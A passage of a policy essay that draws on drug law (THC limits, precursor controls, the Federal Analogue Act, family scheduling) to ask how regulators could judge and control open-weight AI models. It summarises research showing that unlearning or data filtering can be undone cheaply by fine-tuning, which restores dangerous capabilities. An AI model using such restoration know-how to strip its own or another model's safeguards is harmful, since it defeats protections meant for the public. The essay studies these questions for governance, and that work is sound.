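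In November 2025, Congress narrowed the definition of hemp as part of the law that ended a government shutdown. The new definition applies the 0.3% limit to total THC, including THCA (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Finished products are also limited to 0.4 milligrams per container. Both limits also cover other cannabinoids that have effects similar to THC's or that sellers market as having them (Wisconsin Legislature, 2026).

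The cap addresses a different problem, which is that a limit of 0.3% by weight is strict for dried flower but loose for sweets. A 5-gram gummy could contain 15 milligrams of THC and still comply. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, calculates that even a 5-milligram gummy contains nearly 13 times what the new cap allows. Like the phrase "in a quantity liable to abuse" in the 1971 treaty, the cap limits the amount of the drug a buyer gets, however diluted the product is.

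Only one part of the redefinition took effect in November 2026. Products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce have not qualified as hemp since 12 November (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). President Trump had signed a delay of most of the other restrictions on 2 September (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). The total THC limit and the cap are now due on 11 December. So the flower in the example was still hemp under the federal statute in early December.

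If the limit takes effect as planned, federal law will treat that flower as marijuana, because products outside the new definition of hemp count as marijuana or controlled THC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp*. Congress could still change the law. Reed describes a bipartisan bill, introduced on 17 November, that would raise the concentration limit to 1% and regulate sales, while 14 Republican senators have urged the president to oppose any further delay. An industry group told Reed that the restrictions would eliminate 95% of hemp-derived cannabinoid products. Treating a product as what it can become may therefore remove many lawful goods from sale, which gives the affected industry reason to fight the change.

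### What does "readily" mean?

Most of these tests depend on the word "readily". The 1961 and 1971 treaties do not define it, and neither does the American rule on applications for exempt mixtures. Some related rules avoid the word and are stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts a preparation containing a narcotic only if its formula is one from which the narcotic "cannot in practice be removed". The rule for disposing of controlled substances is stricter still, requiring that the substance be permanently altered "through irreversible means", as quoted in Daniels Health's *How does the DEA define “non-retrievable” and what does that requirement mean*. Unlearning that left recoverable knowledge in the weights would fail that standard, however difficult the recovery was.

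United States firearms law defines "readily" in the most detail. The statutory definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. Companies were selling kits of parts that buyers could finish at home, without the serial numbers and background checks that apply to complete guns. In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that covered these kits and defined "readily" as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the quickest or easiest. The rule listed eight relevant factors, each with a counterpart for AI models.

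| Factor | For a gun kit | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does it take to finish the gun? | How long do data preparation, trial runs and training take? |
| Ease | How difficult is the work? | Does ready-made software do it, or must the user devise a method? |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill does the work require? | Could a beginner do it, or only a machine-learning engineer? |
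| Equipment | What tools does the work require? | Is one rented chip enough, or does the user need many? |
| Availability | Can the buyer easily get any missing parts? | Can the user easily get suitable training data? |
| Expense | What does finishing the gun cost? | What does restoration cost, including failed attempts? |
| Scope | How much must the buyer change? | How much further training does the model need? |
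| Feasibility | Would the work damage the gun? | Does the restored model keep its other abilities? |

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2. Its main example was the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the parts of a pistol and took perhaps half an hour to complete. The statute expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks, and the Court reasoned that finishing the kit took no more effort than converting a starter gun.

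The ruling was narrow because the challengers had attacked the rule on its face, arguing that it could not lawfully cover any kit. The government therefore only had to show that some kits fell within the statute. The Court left kits that need more work for later cases and did not decide how many hours of work would put a kit outside the statute.

A list of factors suits products that vary widely, but sellers can't always tell in advance how the law will treat a product. DEA chose concentration limits for that reason. But sellers can design a product around whatever a numerical limit leaves out, as they have with hemp. A regulator of AI models could combine the two approaches by using the factors to choose a realistic modification and then applying a numerical limit to the result.

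For unlearning, the published experiments already answer most of the questions in the table, though not the one about expertise.

### The same tests applied to a model

Both of the drug-law tests carry over to models if a regulator judges each release by its state after a specified, affordable modification. For a published model M and a restoration budget B, the measure would be

judged capability = the highest score of any version of M that costs no more than B to make.

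Total THC has this form: the modification is heating, which costs almost nothing. But chemistry fixes the yield of THC, and no constant like 0.877 exists for models. Testers can try only the methods they know, so their result is a minimum that a better fine-tuning method may exceed. The regulator would therefore have to specify the data, computing, skill and time that testers may use, and update these as methods improve.

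The recoverability test checks whether a user within the budget can bring out a dangerous capability that is still in a model's weights. It applies to refusal training and to most unlearning. Because the knowledge is already there, testers should need little or no material on the dangerous subject to recover it. A regulator applying the test to Zephyr-7B after unlearning would record at least the 61.6% it scored after the ten harmless examples, not the 29.9% it scored before them. This kind of unlearning resembles the simple dilution that the 1931 treaty refused to exempt.

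A model fails the convertibility test if a user within the budget can teach it a dangerous capability that it lacks. The test applies to data filtering, and testers have to supply the missing material or the best substitute that the public can obtain. The filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues restored for about $80 would fail at any realistic budget. Evo 2 might pass, at least for a budget like that of Black and colleagues. After they trained it further, it was only a little better than guessing at identifying mutations that evade antibodies.

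The budget is the most important choice in the convertibility test. If it is too low, a model that a small team could easily convert will pass, and if it is too high, every capable model will fail, the problem the Vienna delegates avoided in 1971. One way to choose the budget is to spend the same amount trying to convert a model that is already public and compare the results. If $80 makes the older model just as dangerous, blocking the new release adds little protection.

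## Could the inputs for restoring a capability be controlled like drug precursors?

A regulator that finds users could cheaply restore a model's dangerous capability can block the model's release, or allow it and control the inputs needed to restore the capability, such as data, computing power or the services that supply them. Governments take the second approach with many industrial chemicals that can be used to make drugs, allowing their sale but supervising the trade. These rules have sometimes sharply reduced the supply of a drug, though seldom for long.

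### How precursor control works

The UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking sets the international rules for precursors. Its two tables list chemicals that illicit manufacturers frequently use. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 experts that monitors the drug treaties, reports that the tables held 51 chemicals at the end of 2024 (*Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture*, 2025).

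INCB or a member state can propose a new entry. INCB then assesses how often illicit manufacturers use the chemical, how serious the resulting drug problem is, how much lawful industry depends on it, and how easily either group could switch to a substitute. At least 36 of the 53 members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs must vote for the listing, which, according to UNODC, takes effect 180 days after the UN informs governments.

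For chemicals in either table, governments must monitor manufacture and trade and warn each other of suspicious shipments. Traders must label the chemicals properly and keep the paperwork for at least two years. For Table I chemicals, an importing country can also ask exporting countries to send it a pre-export notice for every shipment, and they must then do so. The importing country's officials can then check that the buyer exists and has a lawful need for the chemical before the cargo leaves.

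Governments send 30,000 to 35,000 of these notices a year through INCB's online system, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). In March 2025, authorities used the system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had been in Table I for three months. Mishra (2026) reports INCB's estimate that traffickers could have made up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses from those three tons.

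The United States has two lists of its own. List I covers chemicals that are important to making a controlled drug, such as ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. List II covers other chemicals that drug makers use, including common solvents. The Controlled Substances Act and DEA's regulations impose these main duties:

- A company that distributes, imports or exports List I chemicals must register with DEA, which can refuse an applicant with poor safeguards or a record of violations. Traders in List II chemicals do not have to register.
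- Many of the duties apply only above a threshold quantity, which counts everything a customer buys in a month. For domestic sales of acetone, a common solvent, the threshold is 50 gallons.
- The seller must check the buyer's identity and keep a record of each regulated sale for two years.
- The seller must report orders of extraordinary size, unusual methods of payment or delivery, and anything else that suggests the buyer will make drugs.
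- Importers and exporters must notify DEA before a regulated shipment moves.

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 applied similar rules to shops. According to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, a customer can buy at most 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month and must show identification and ask for the medicine at the counter. Retailers must also keep a logbook of purchasers. An adult taking the maximum daily dose of 240 milligrams for 30 days would use 7.2 grams, so the limit leaves room for ordinary treatment. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription.

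International control depends on reports from governments, and many report late or incompletely. By the June 2024 deadline, only 81 of the treaty's 191 member states had sent INCB their data for 2023. The total reached 115 by November, but many forms lacked the details INCB needs to spot new trafficking methods.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The best-known success of precursor control began in May 1995, when the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated the sudden shortage as a natural experiment, comparing California data on drug prices, purity, medical admissions and arrests from before and after the closures (The New Republic, *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*).

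| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
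| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The Oregonian newspaper, however, reported falls in both crime and addiction during this shortage and another in 1998–99, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Dobkin and Nicosia's result deserves more weight because they tested for an effect on crime directly.

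The shortage affected the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected region for comparison. The case for cause and effect rests on the timing and size of the changes, which were so abrupt that coincidence is unlikely. It is harder to tell how long the effects would have lasted if nothing else had changed in the drug market, a problem Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) raise in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*. They describe the 1995 shortage as one of the largest and most abrupt falls in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years, so its effects may be a poor guide to those of ordinary enforcement.

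A temporary shortage is still useful. Hospitals saw far fewer methamphetamine patients for months, and the shortage may have kept some people from ever starting the drug. But closing two companies did not remove the demand for precursors, and traffickers found other sources.

### Retail limits and imported drugs

From 1988 to 2005, American lawmakers closed off one source of methamphetamine precursors after another. Dobkin and colleagues report that producers responded to each federal law before 2005 by switching to a source the law did not cover.

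| Law passed | What it regulated | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Tablets and other processed forms |
| 1993 | Over-the-counter ephedrine products | Pseudoephedrine products |
| 1996 | Larger sales of products containing either chemical | Blister packs |
| 2000 | Smaller sales of the same products, down to 9 grams | Blister packs |
| 2005 | Retail sales of cold medicines, including blister packs | Methamphetamine made abroad |

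Thirty-five states passed their own retail limits between 2004 and 2006, mostly before the federal limits took effect. Because they acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had limits with states that did not yet have them. The basic calculation is

effect = change in states with new limits − change in other states over the same period.

The subtraction removes trends that affected the whole country. Dobkin and colleagues also allowed for separate trends in each state. They estimate that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. The number of small laboratories fell most.

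Early figures had looked even better. In 2005 testimony, the DEA reported that laboratory seizures fell 51% in Oklahoma and about 42% in Oregon after those states restricted sales. But these were simple comparisons with the previous year, and laboratory numbers nationwide had already stabilised.

The limits brought a real benefit by reducing the number of home laboratories, which produce toxic waste, but methamphetamine use did not fall. Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence of change in the drug's purity-adjusted price, in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or in drug arrests. They conclude that users obtained methamphetamine from outside their own state, and note that imports from Mexico were rising at about the same time.

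Production continued to move abroad. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram in the United States dropped from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. These figures show that precursor rules failed to keep the drug scarce, but they do not prove that the rules made it cheaper, because many things affect drug prices.

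Mexico had also restricted the chemicals, but its traffickers switched to a production method with different starting materials, so controls on cold medicine had little effect on them. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, the new method allowed larger and purer batches, and by 2010 it accounted for most methamphetamine in the United States.

### Substitutes made to avoid the lists

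Traffickers can also keep their production method and replace a listed chemical with a closely related unlisted one. A designer precursor is a substance made for this purpose, usually with no lawful use. One kind, which INCB calls a "masked" precursor, is a disguised form of a listed chemical. The supplier ships the unlisted form, which the buyer can easily convert back.

Designer precursors appeared around 2010 and soon displaced the chemicals on the lists. In 2023, authorities in the European Union seized 142.5 tonnes of key precursors, the chemicals that supply the core of a drug's molecule, and about 90% were designer precursors, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Worldwide, governments reported 147 different substances in incidents involving precursors or equipment in the year to November 2024, of which only 18 were under international control.

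Listing substitutes one at a time is slow. Each needs an assessment, a vote and a waiting period, and suppliers may have switched to another chemical by then. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs therefore called in 2022 for controls on groups of related chemicals. INCB recommended the first such listing in November 2023 to anticipate replacements that manufacturers might try, according to the UN Information Service (2023).

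The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND) approved the listing in March 2024, adding two fentanyl precursors and 16 closely related substances from two families. Authorities had never detected most of the 16, so they did not meet the treaty's usual requirement for evidence of illicit use. Every CND member voted for them anyway, according to the European Commission. The listing took effect on 3 December 2024, about a year after INCB's recommendation.

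Several countries, including Canada, Mexico, China and the United States, list whole families of chemicals in their own laws. DEA's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical*, for example, proposes to control a chemical and its related forms in a single rule. INCB also keeps a watch list for substances outside the treaty tables. It includes substances that people can turn into a listed precursor "by readily applicable means", which applies a convertibility test to precursors themselves.

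Listing a whole family of substances puts little burden on lawful industry when nobody has a lawful use for them. This makes it a good way to control designer precursors, but chemists can still look for substitutes outside the family. A speaker at the Commission's March 2024 session, quoted by CND Blog, said that scheduling works but "we will not schedule our way out" of the problem.

It is too early to judge how the 2024 family listing has affected drug supply. An immediate fall in seizures of the 16 substances would not show that the listing had reduced supply, because traffickers might have switched to something investigators had not yet identified.

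### When does controlling an input work?

The history of precursor control suggests four conditions for success:

- Producers cannot make the product without the input.
- Few suppliers can provide it.
- Officials can see it move.
- Producers cannot easily replace it.

In 1995, the supply of methamphetamine precursors came close to meeting all four. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so there were few factories, and the DEA could disrupt the market by closing two companies. At the pharmacy stage, however, pseudoephedrine had thousands of sellers and millions of buyers. A precursor may therefore be easy to control at one stage of its supply chain and very hard at the next.

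Trade records can also mislead officials about where chemicals have been. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, a study of shipments from January 2020 to April 2026, found that some apparent transit hubs were only places where companies had registered, and the chemicals had never passed through them.

Purchase limits also require illicit users to need much more of a product than lawful users do. Someone with a cold needs a few grams of pseudoephedrine, while a large illicit laboratory needs kilograms. The opposite is often true of fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a model on 100 million tokens of medical records uses 100 times as much computing as someone who uses 1 million tokens to restore a capability in the same model. Any limit on computing low enough to prevent the restoration would also block the hospital's training.

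The conditions give mixed results for the inputs to restoration:

| Input | Is it necessary? | Few suppliers? | Visible? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before release | Yes | Yes, one developer | Yes | Only if no similar open-weight model exists |
| Weights after release | Yes | No | Mostly not | Only if no similar open-weight model exists |
| Hazardous data, for a model after unlearning | Often not | No | No | No |
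| Hazardous data, for a model with filtered training data | Usually | Only for unpublished data | Only where the holder controls access | Partly |
| Computing | Yes | No | Only in large amounts | No |
| Fine-tuning services | No | Fairly few | Yes | No |
| Hosting platforms | No | A few large ones | Yes, for public files | No |

### The released weights

Model weights are the input most like a drug precursor, because they spare the user the cost of pretraining. A single developer holds them until release, so a government has one company to deal with and time to act.

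The United States has already used export law to cut off access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the country. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights, but it also cut off all lawful users.

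No company could do the same with published weights, and Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. For weights, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication. A rule modelled on pre-export notices would require developers to notify a regulator of a planned release early enough for testing and a decision. After release, anyone who downloads the weights can supply them to others, so copies are much harder to control than chemicals.

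Even a rule that applies at release works only if users have no good alternative. If another developer has already published a similar model, or a developer in a country without the rule publishes an equivalent one a month later, people who want to restore the capability can start from that model. As with Mexican methamphetamine, the restriction would then change where the product comes from more than how much of it is available.

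### Hazardous data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that regulators should pay more attention to data. They object to rules based only on a model's size or the computing used to train it, because a small model with the right data can outperform a large general one. In their main example, a test of picking out objects in images, a specialised model with 170 million weights scored 81.7, while a general model with 3 billion weights scored 73.4. This shows why a limit on model size could miss a dangerous biological capability, but not how much data such a capability would take.

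The value of controlling data depends on how the developer made the model safe. Controls would do little for a model that has undergone unlearning, since ten harmless examples from biology papers can restore most of the knowledge. To control such examples, a regulator would have to restrict a large share of ordinary scientific writing. A family listing would make this worse by extending the restrictions to similar biology texts, which are also harmless and have lawful uses.

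For a model with filtered training data, users do need material on the missing subject. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed tiered access to biological data, similar to the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most data would remain open. Users would have to prove their identity and explain their work to access a small amount of sensitive data, and they might have to analyse the most dangerous data on a secure computer without taking a copy. The US National Institutes of Health already requires approval for access to some human genetic data, though it does so to protect donors' privacy.

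A new access rule would do little about capabilities that users can restore from data that is already public. Anyone can download the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and the rule would not erase existing copies. But genomes are only part of what a model needs. Experimental results that link particular mutations to traits such as transmissibility or resistance to treatment may be more useful for a dangerous model, and laboratories have yet to produce much of this data, so a rule could still cover it.

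Related data can also partly replace restricted data, which is how the retrained Evo 2 improved slightly on a virus missing from its training data. A regulator who restricted only data on the most dangerous viruses would have to test whether data on related viruses could replace it.

A third difficulty is that users can give a model the data without training it. Gupta and colleagues count everything a model receives in use as data, including documents that software finds and adds to the prompt. Even a model trained on filtered data can draw on those documents. An access rule would therefore need to restrict reading and copying the data as well as training on it.

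Scientists would bear most of the burden. Designer precursors have almost no lawful use, but researchers need data on dangerous viruses to develop vaccines and track outbreaks. Slow approvals could delay that work in an emergency, and scientists without a well-known institution behind them might find it hard to get access at all. Supporters can answer that only a narrow tier of data would need approval, and that officials could approve trusted laboratories in advance. Whether the system is tolerable depends on how narrow officials keep that tier. If it includes every dataset that mentions a pathogen, the rule will obstruct a great deal of research and still not restrict older data that is already public.

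### Computing and fine-tuning services

Everyone who fine-tunes a model needs computing power, and many people rent it from cloud providers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Banks and chemical sellers have similar duties to know their customers.

Large training runs are easy to notice because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Several American policies and bills set their thresholds at about 10²⁶ operations in total, as Gupta and colleagues document. Restoration takes far less. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 1 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the threshold is

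10²⁶ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2.4 billion times higher.

For a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, the threshold would still be about 17 million times the compute needed for restoration. A threshold low enough to catch restoration would also catch most ordinary fine-tuning.

Suspicious orders can be reported without a fixed threshold, but the seller has to notice something odd. A chemical company knows what it is selling and can ask why a small business wants a tonne of it. A cloud provider rents out general-purpose machines and usually does not inspect customers' files, and renting one chip for an afternoon is a normal order. Requiring providers to examine every customer's data would expose medical records and trade secrets, and a customer could still encrypt the files or use a computer at home.

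The European Commission describes another weakness of customer checks. About 3,500 European companies must verify buyers' declarations of how they will use a precursor. This costs the companies about €22.5 million a year, yet they have no adequate way to confirm that the declarations are true. A cloud provider that only asks customers about their plans would have the same problem.

Supporters of customer checks can point out that even when the checks fail to prevent someone from making a dangerous derivative model, records of verified accounts might help investigators trace that person. The checks are also more useful for the largest open-weight models, because few users own enough chips to run them and most would depend on a commercial provider, though that provider could be in another country.

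Managed fine-tuning services are easier to supervise than rented machines because the company does the training itself, so it can examine the customer's data and test the resulting model. Providers could screen for hazardous biology, refuse suspicious jobs and share warnings. This is a sensible safeguard for hosted models, because the customer has no other way to change the weights. With an open-weight model, the customer can avoid these checks by renting an ordinary machine and running free software.

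Such checks would probably have the most effect on people with little skill, who depend on a convenient service. Retail limits on pseudoephedrine similarly affected small laboratories the most. But methamphetamine users could buy imported drugs instead of making their own. Likewise, if someone else has published a restored version of a model, a beginner can use that instead of fine-tuning one.

### Hosting platforms

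Hosting platforms distribute those restored versions. Most people who want an open-weight model get it from one of a few large websites, such as Hugging Face. People can restore a model without a platform, but platforms save later users from having to do it themselves. Platform operators can also see what people upload.

Several duties from precursor law would suit platforms that host models. A platform could verify the identity of people who upload modified versions of the most capable models and keep records of those uploads. It could report suspicious files to a regulator and remove a model after a test confirms that the capability has been restored. Platforms could also share warnings, so that someone whose upload is removed from one site cannot simply post it on another. Governments already share similar warnings about chemicals through INCB's incident system, which had more than 700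 active users in 130 countries and territories by November 2024. Those users had shared over 4,800 incidents.

The main practical difficulty is recognising a restored model. A customs laboratory can identify even a mislabelled chemical by testing a sample, but a platform has to run each model and ask it the right questions. Software can compare an uploaded file with known copies, but a small amount of further training changes the weights, so the file no longer matches exactly. A platform could keep testing affordable by concentrating on derivatives of a few high-risk models, or on files that many people download.

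Developers may object that identity checks would discourage harmless work, since most derivative models have nothing to do with weapons. Some people also have good reasons to publish anonymously, for example because their government restricts research. A platform could partly address this objection by checking uploaders' identities privately and letting them publish under pseudonyms. But it would then hold sensitive records that a government might demand or a thief might steal.

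Uploaders can also move a removed model to a foreign website or a file-sharing network, where a regulator has much less influence. Removing the model from a large platform would still make it harder to find and to trust, because a stranger's copy could contain malicious software. This would deter some casual users, but a determined group would need to find only one working copy.

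## Would an analogue law reach modified models?

A platform that wants to remove restored models first has to decide which uploads count as restored. A list of banned files would soon go out of date, as a list of banned drugs does when chemists change a few atoms. Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Federal Analogue Act) to stop those chemists. Prosecutors can use it against an unlisted drug that is close enough to a listed one. A similar law for AI would have to define what makes two models close.

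### Three tests for an analogue

The Act's definition has three clauses:

- (i) The substance has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- (ii) Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater.
- (iii) A particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

Congress joined the clauses with "or", so on a literal reading any one of them is enough. Judge Babcock (1992), in *US v Damon S Forbes*, rejected that reading because of what it would ban. Under clause (ii) alone, concentrated caffeine and alcohol would be illegal analogues. Under clause (iii) alone, powdered sugar would become one as soon as a dealer passed it off as cocaine. An earlier House bill had the same three clauses with an "and" after the first, and Babcock could find no explanation for its disappearance. Most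 courts have since reached the same conclusion, according to Judge Collins (2023), in *USA v. Galecki*. In practice, then:

analogue = similar structure AND (similar effect OR claimed effect)

The Act treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug only to the extent that someone intends it for human consumption, so a laboratory can study a new compound without breaking this law. Courts infer intent from the product's marketing and price, and from whether the seller hides the business. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a label that rules out human use does not by itself prove that the seller didn't intend it. The defendants in *Galecki* labelled their smokable product as potpourri, but they sold it mainly to smoke shops, at more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri.

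Prosecutors have also used the Act against GBL, an industrial chemical that has no drug effect of its own but that the body quickly converts to GHB, a controlled sedative. In a 2002 case, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Act apply to GBL. The trial judge had reasoned that nobody would swallow GBL except to feel the effects of GHB. This is the closest the case law comes to a reversible product. However, the body converts GBL without any effort from the user, whereas someone has to restore a modified model.

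### Disputes over similarity

The defendants in *Forbes* had sold AET, an antidepressant from 1960 that its maker withdrew because of side effects. Anyone could still buy it from chemical suppliers. Prosecutors called it an analogue of two hallucinogens, DMT and DET. One DEA chemist agreed because all three belong to the same chemical family, but another disagreed because a nitrogen-containing part of the AET molecule has a different structure. The US attorney's office had once declined to prosecute one of the defendants over AET. Babcock dismissed the case, holding that the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET. If the government's own chemists could not agree, ordinary people had no way to know in advance whether a sale was legal, and guilt would depend on a "battle of the experts".

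Other courts have been much less receptive. Every federal appeals court to consider the question by 2005 had held that the definition was not too vague, according to a ruling quoted in *United States v. Michael Lane*, published by Counsel Stack. In *Galecki*, the defendants sold XLR-11, a synthetic form of the active compounds in cannabis, before the government listed it. The prosecution compared it with JWH-018, already in Schedule I. The two molecules have an identical core, but XLR-11 has an extra fluorine atom and a different group of atoms in place of one of the ring structures. The court upheld the drug convictions, reasoning that prosecutors can prove similarity by showing that two molecules share a significant core and that the remaining differences don't materially change the substance's "relevant characteristics".

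The defence lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, pointing out in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024) that experts on both sides had agreed that "substantially similar" has no scientific definition. The trial judge told the jurors to give the phrase its everyday meaning. A former DEA chemist had testified for the defence that the two structures were not similar. The lawyers also objected that the appeals court's approach makes the structural test redundant, because a shared core is common in medicinal chemistry and the "relevant characteristics" are mostly effects.

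Government lawyers replied in the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024) that a law can be hard to apply in some cases without being vague. They added that prosecutors must also prove a similar effect and a guilty state of mind, which protects people who break the law by accident. This answers the fairness objection well, but it does little to make the structural test predictable. Another jury acquitted a retailer that had sold the same company's XLR-11 products. The *Galecki* jury acquitted the defendants over AM-2201, which differs from JWH-018 only by the fluorine atom and so is closer to it than XLR-11 is. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so they may have acquitted for reasons other than chemistry.

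According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Justice Department also considers analogue cases burdensome because each one raises complex scientific questions. Some new drugs fall outside the definition of an analogue because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several classes of drug at once. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, argues for replacing the Act because it makes jurors settle difficult questions of chemistry while manufacturers switch to new compounds.

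### What the seller has to know

Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video shop in Virginia. Some of the labels said the contents were not for human consumption or contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to convict. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error had mattered.

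Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled. They can prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled it, even without knowing what it was, or that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without having heard of the Analogue Act.

Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with part of the reasoning. Someone who knows that a powder is heroin almost certainly knows that heroin is illegal, but this does not hold for obscure drugs. Roberts gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, and doubted that readers could tell which is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

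Prosecutors rarely have direct proof of what a defendant knew, so they rely on how the defendant behaved. In *Galecki*, the company kept secret storage units, imported mislabelled chemicals from China and changed its active ingredient each time the government listed the previous one. A former employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The court also accepted that a jury could convict defendants who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out.

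### Banning a whole chemical family

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by defining a family of drugs in advance. In February 2018, DEA temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order covers any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to particular parts of the molecule. A chemist can check a new compound against this definition without testing its effects, and a jury doesn't have to decide whether the compound is similar to a listed drug.

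Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act) in 2025. The government may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but under the bill the Senate passed, a substance that fits is illegal even if it isn't listed.

It is hard to tell how much the class ban achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* records only two people sentenced in federal court for trafficking substances covered by the class definition in the 2019 financial year, and one in 2020. Courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking ordinary fentanyl in 2019 and 3,639 in 2024. The ban may have stopped traffickers from making new variants, or they may have had little reason to make them while fentanyl was plentiful. Fentanyl-related overdose deaths kept rising under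 the temporary order, as a committee chair noted at a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing. Nitazenes, a family of strong opioids outside the fentanyl definition, became more common in the American drug supply after 2019, though this does not prove that the ban caused the switch.

A family definition also covers compounds that nobody has tested. Some may be harmless, and one might be useful as a medicine or an antidote, but Schedule I status makes them harder to study. Over 100 civil rights groups objected to the fentanyl ban because it exposed more people to mandatory minimum sentences. Federal agencies proposed a faster way to move a substance to a lower schedule if it turned out to be less dangerous. The HALT Fentanyl Act eases some of the burden on research through expedited procedures for researchers already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs, if certain federal departments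 conduct or fund the study or the drug has federal clearance for human trials.

The United Kingdom has used family definitions, which it calls generic definitions, since the 1970s. In April 2010, it banned the stimulant mephedrone along with many related compounds. Sellers switched to naphyrone, which the definition did not cover, and the government banned it three months later. A definition of synthetic cannabinoids adopted in 2016 was instead too broad. The drafters had to exempt several ordinary medicines by name, including the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, and the government narrowed the definition in 2019 because it still covered many research compounds.

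### Banning an effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effect rather than their chemical structure. It prohibits supplying, for human consumption, any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition alone would ban coffee and beer, so Parliament exempted alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempted approved scientific research and made simple possession a crime only in prisons.

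The Act ended most open sales of "legal highs", and hundreds of shops stopped stocking them. A Home Office review in 2018 found that use had fallen among the general population but persisted among homeless people, and that street dealers had taken over much of the trade. Because the law covers every substitute, sellers could not switch to another legal drug, and the trade moved underground.

Even under an effect-based law, people can dispute what counts as an effect. In 2016, the government's scientific advisers concluded that "poppers" fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, by acting on blood vessels. Two years later, in a case about laughing gas, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect is enough.

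The US Congress considered but did not enact a 2017 bill, the *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act*, that would have created a new schedule for drugs similar to controlled drugs in structure and in "actual or predicted" effect. Because a predicted effect would have been enough, the government could have acted before anyone had taken the drug.

### Applying the tests to models

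Each of the Analogue Act's tests has a rough counterpart for AI. Suppose a regulator has restricted a model, R, because of a dangerous capability and wants to know whether another model, M, is an analogue.

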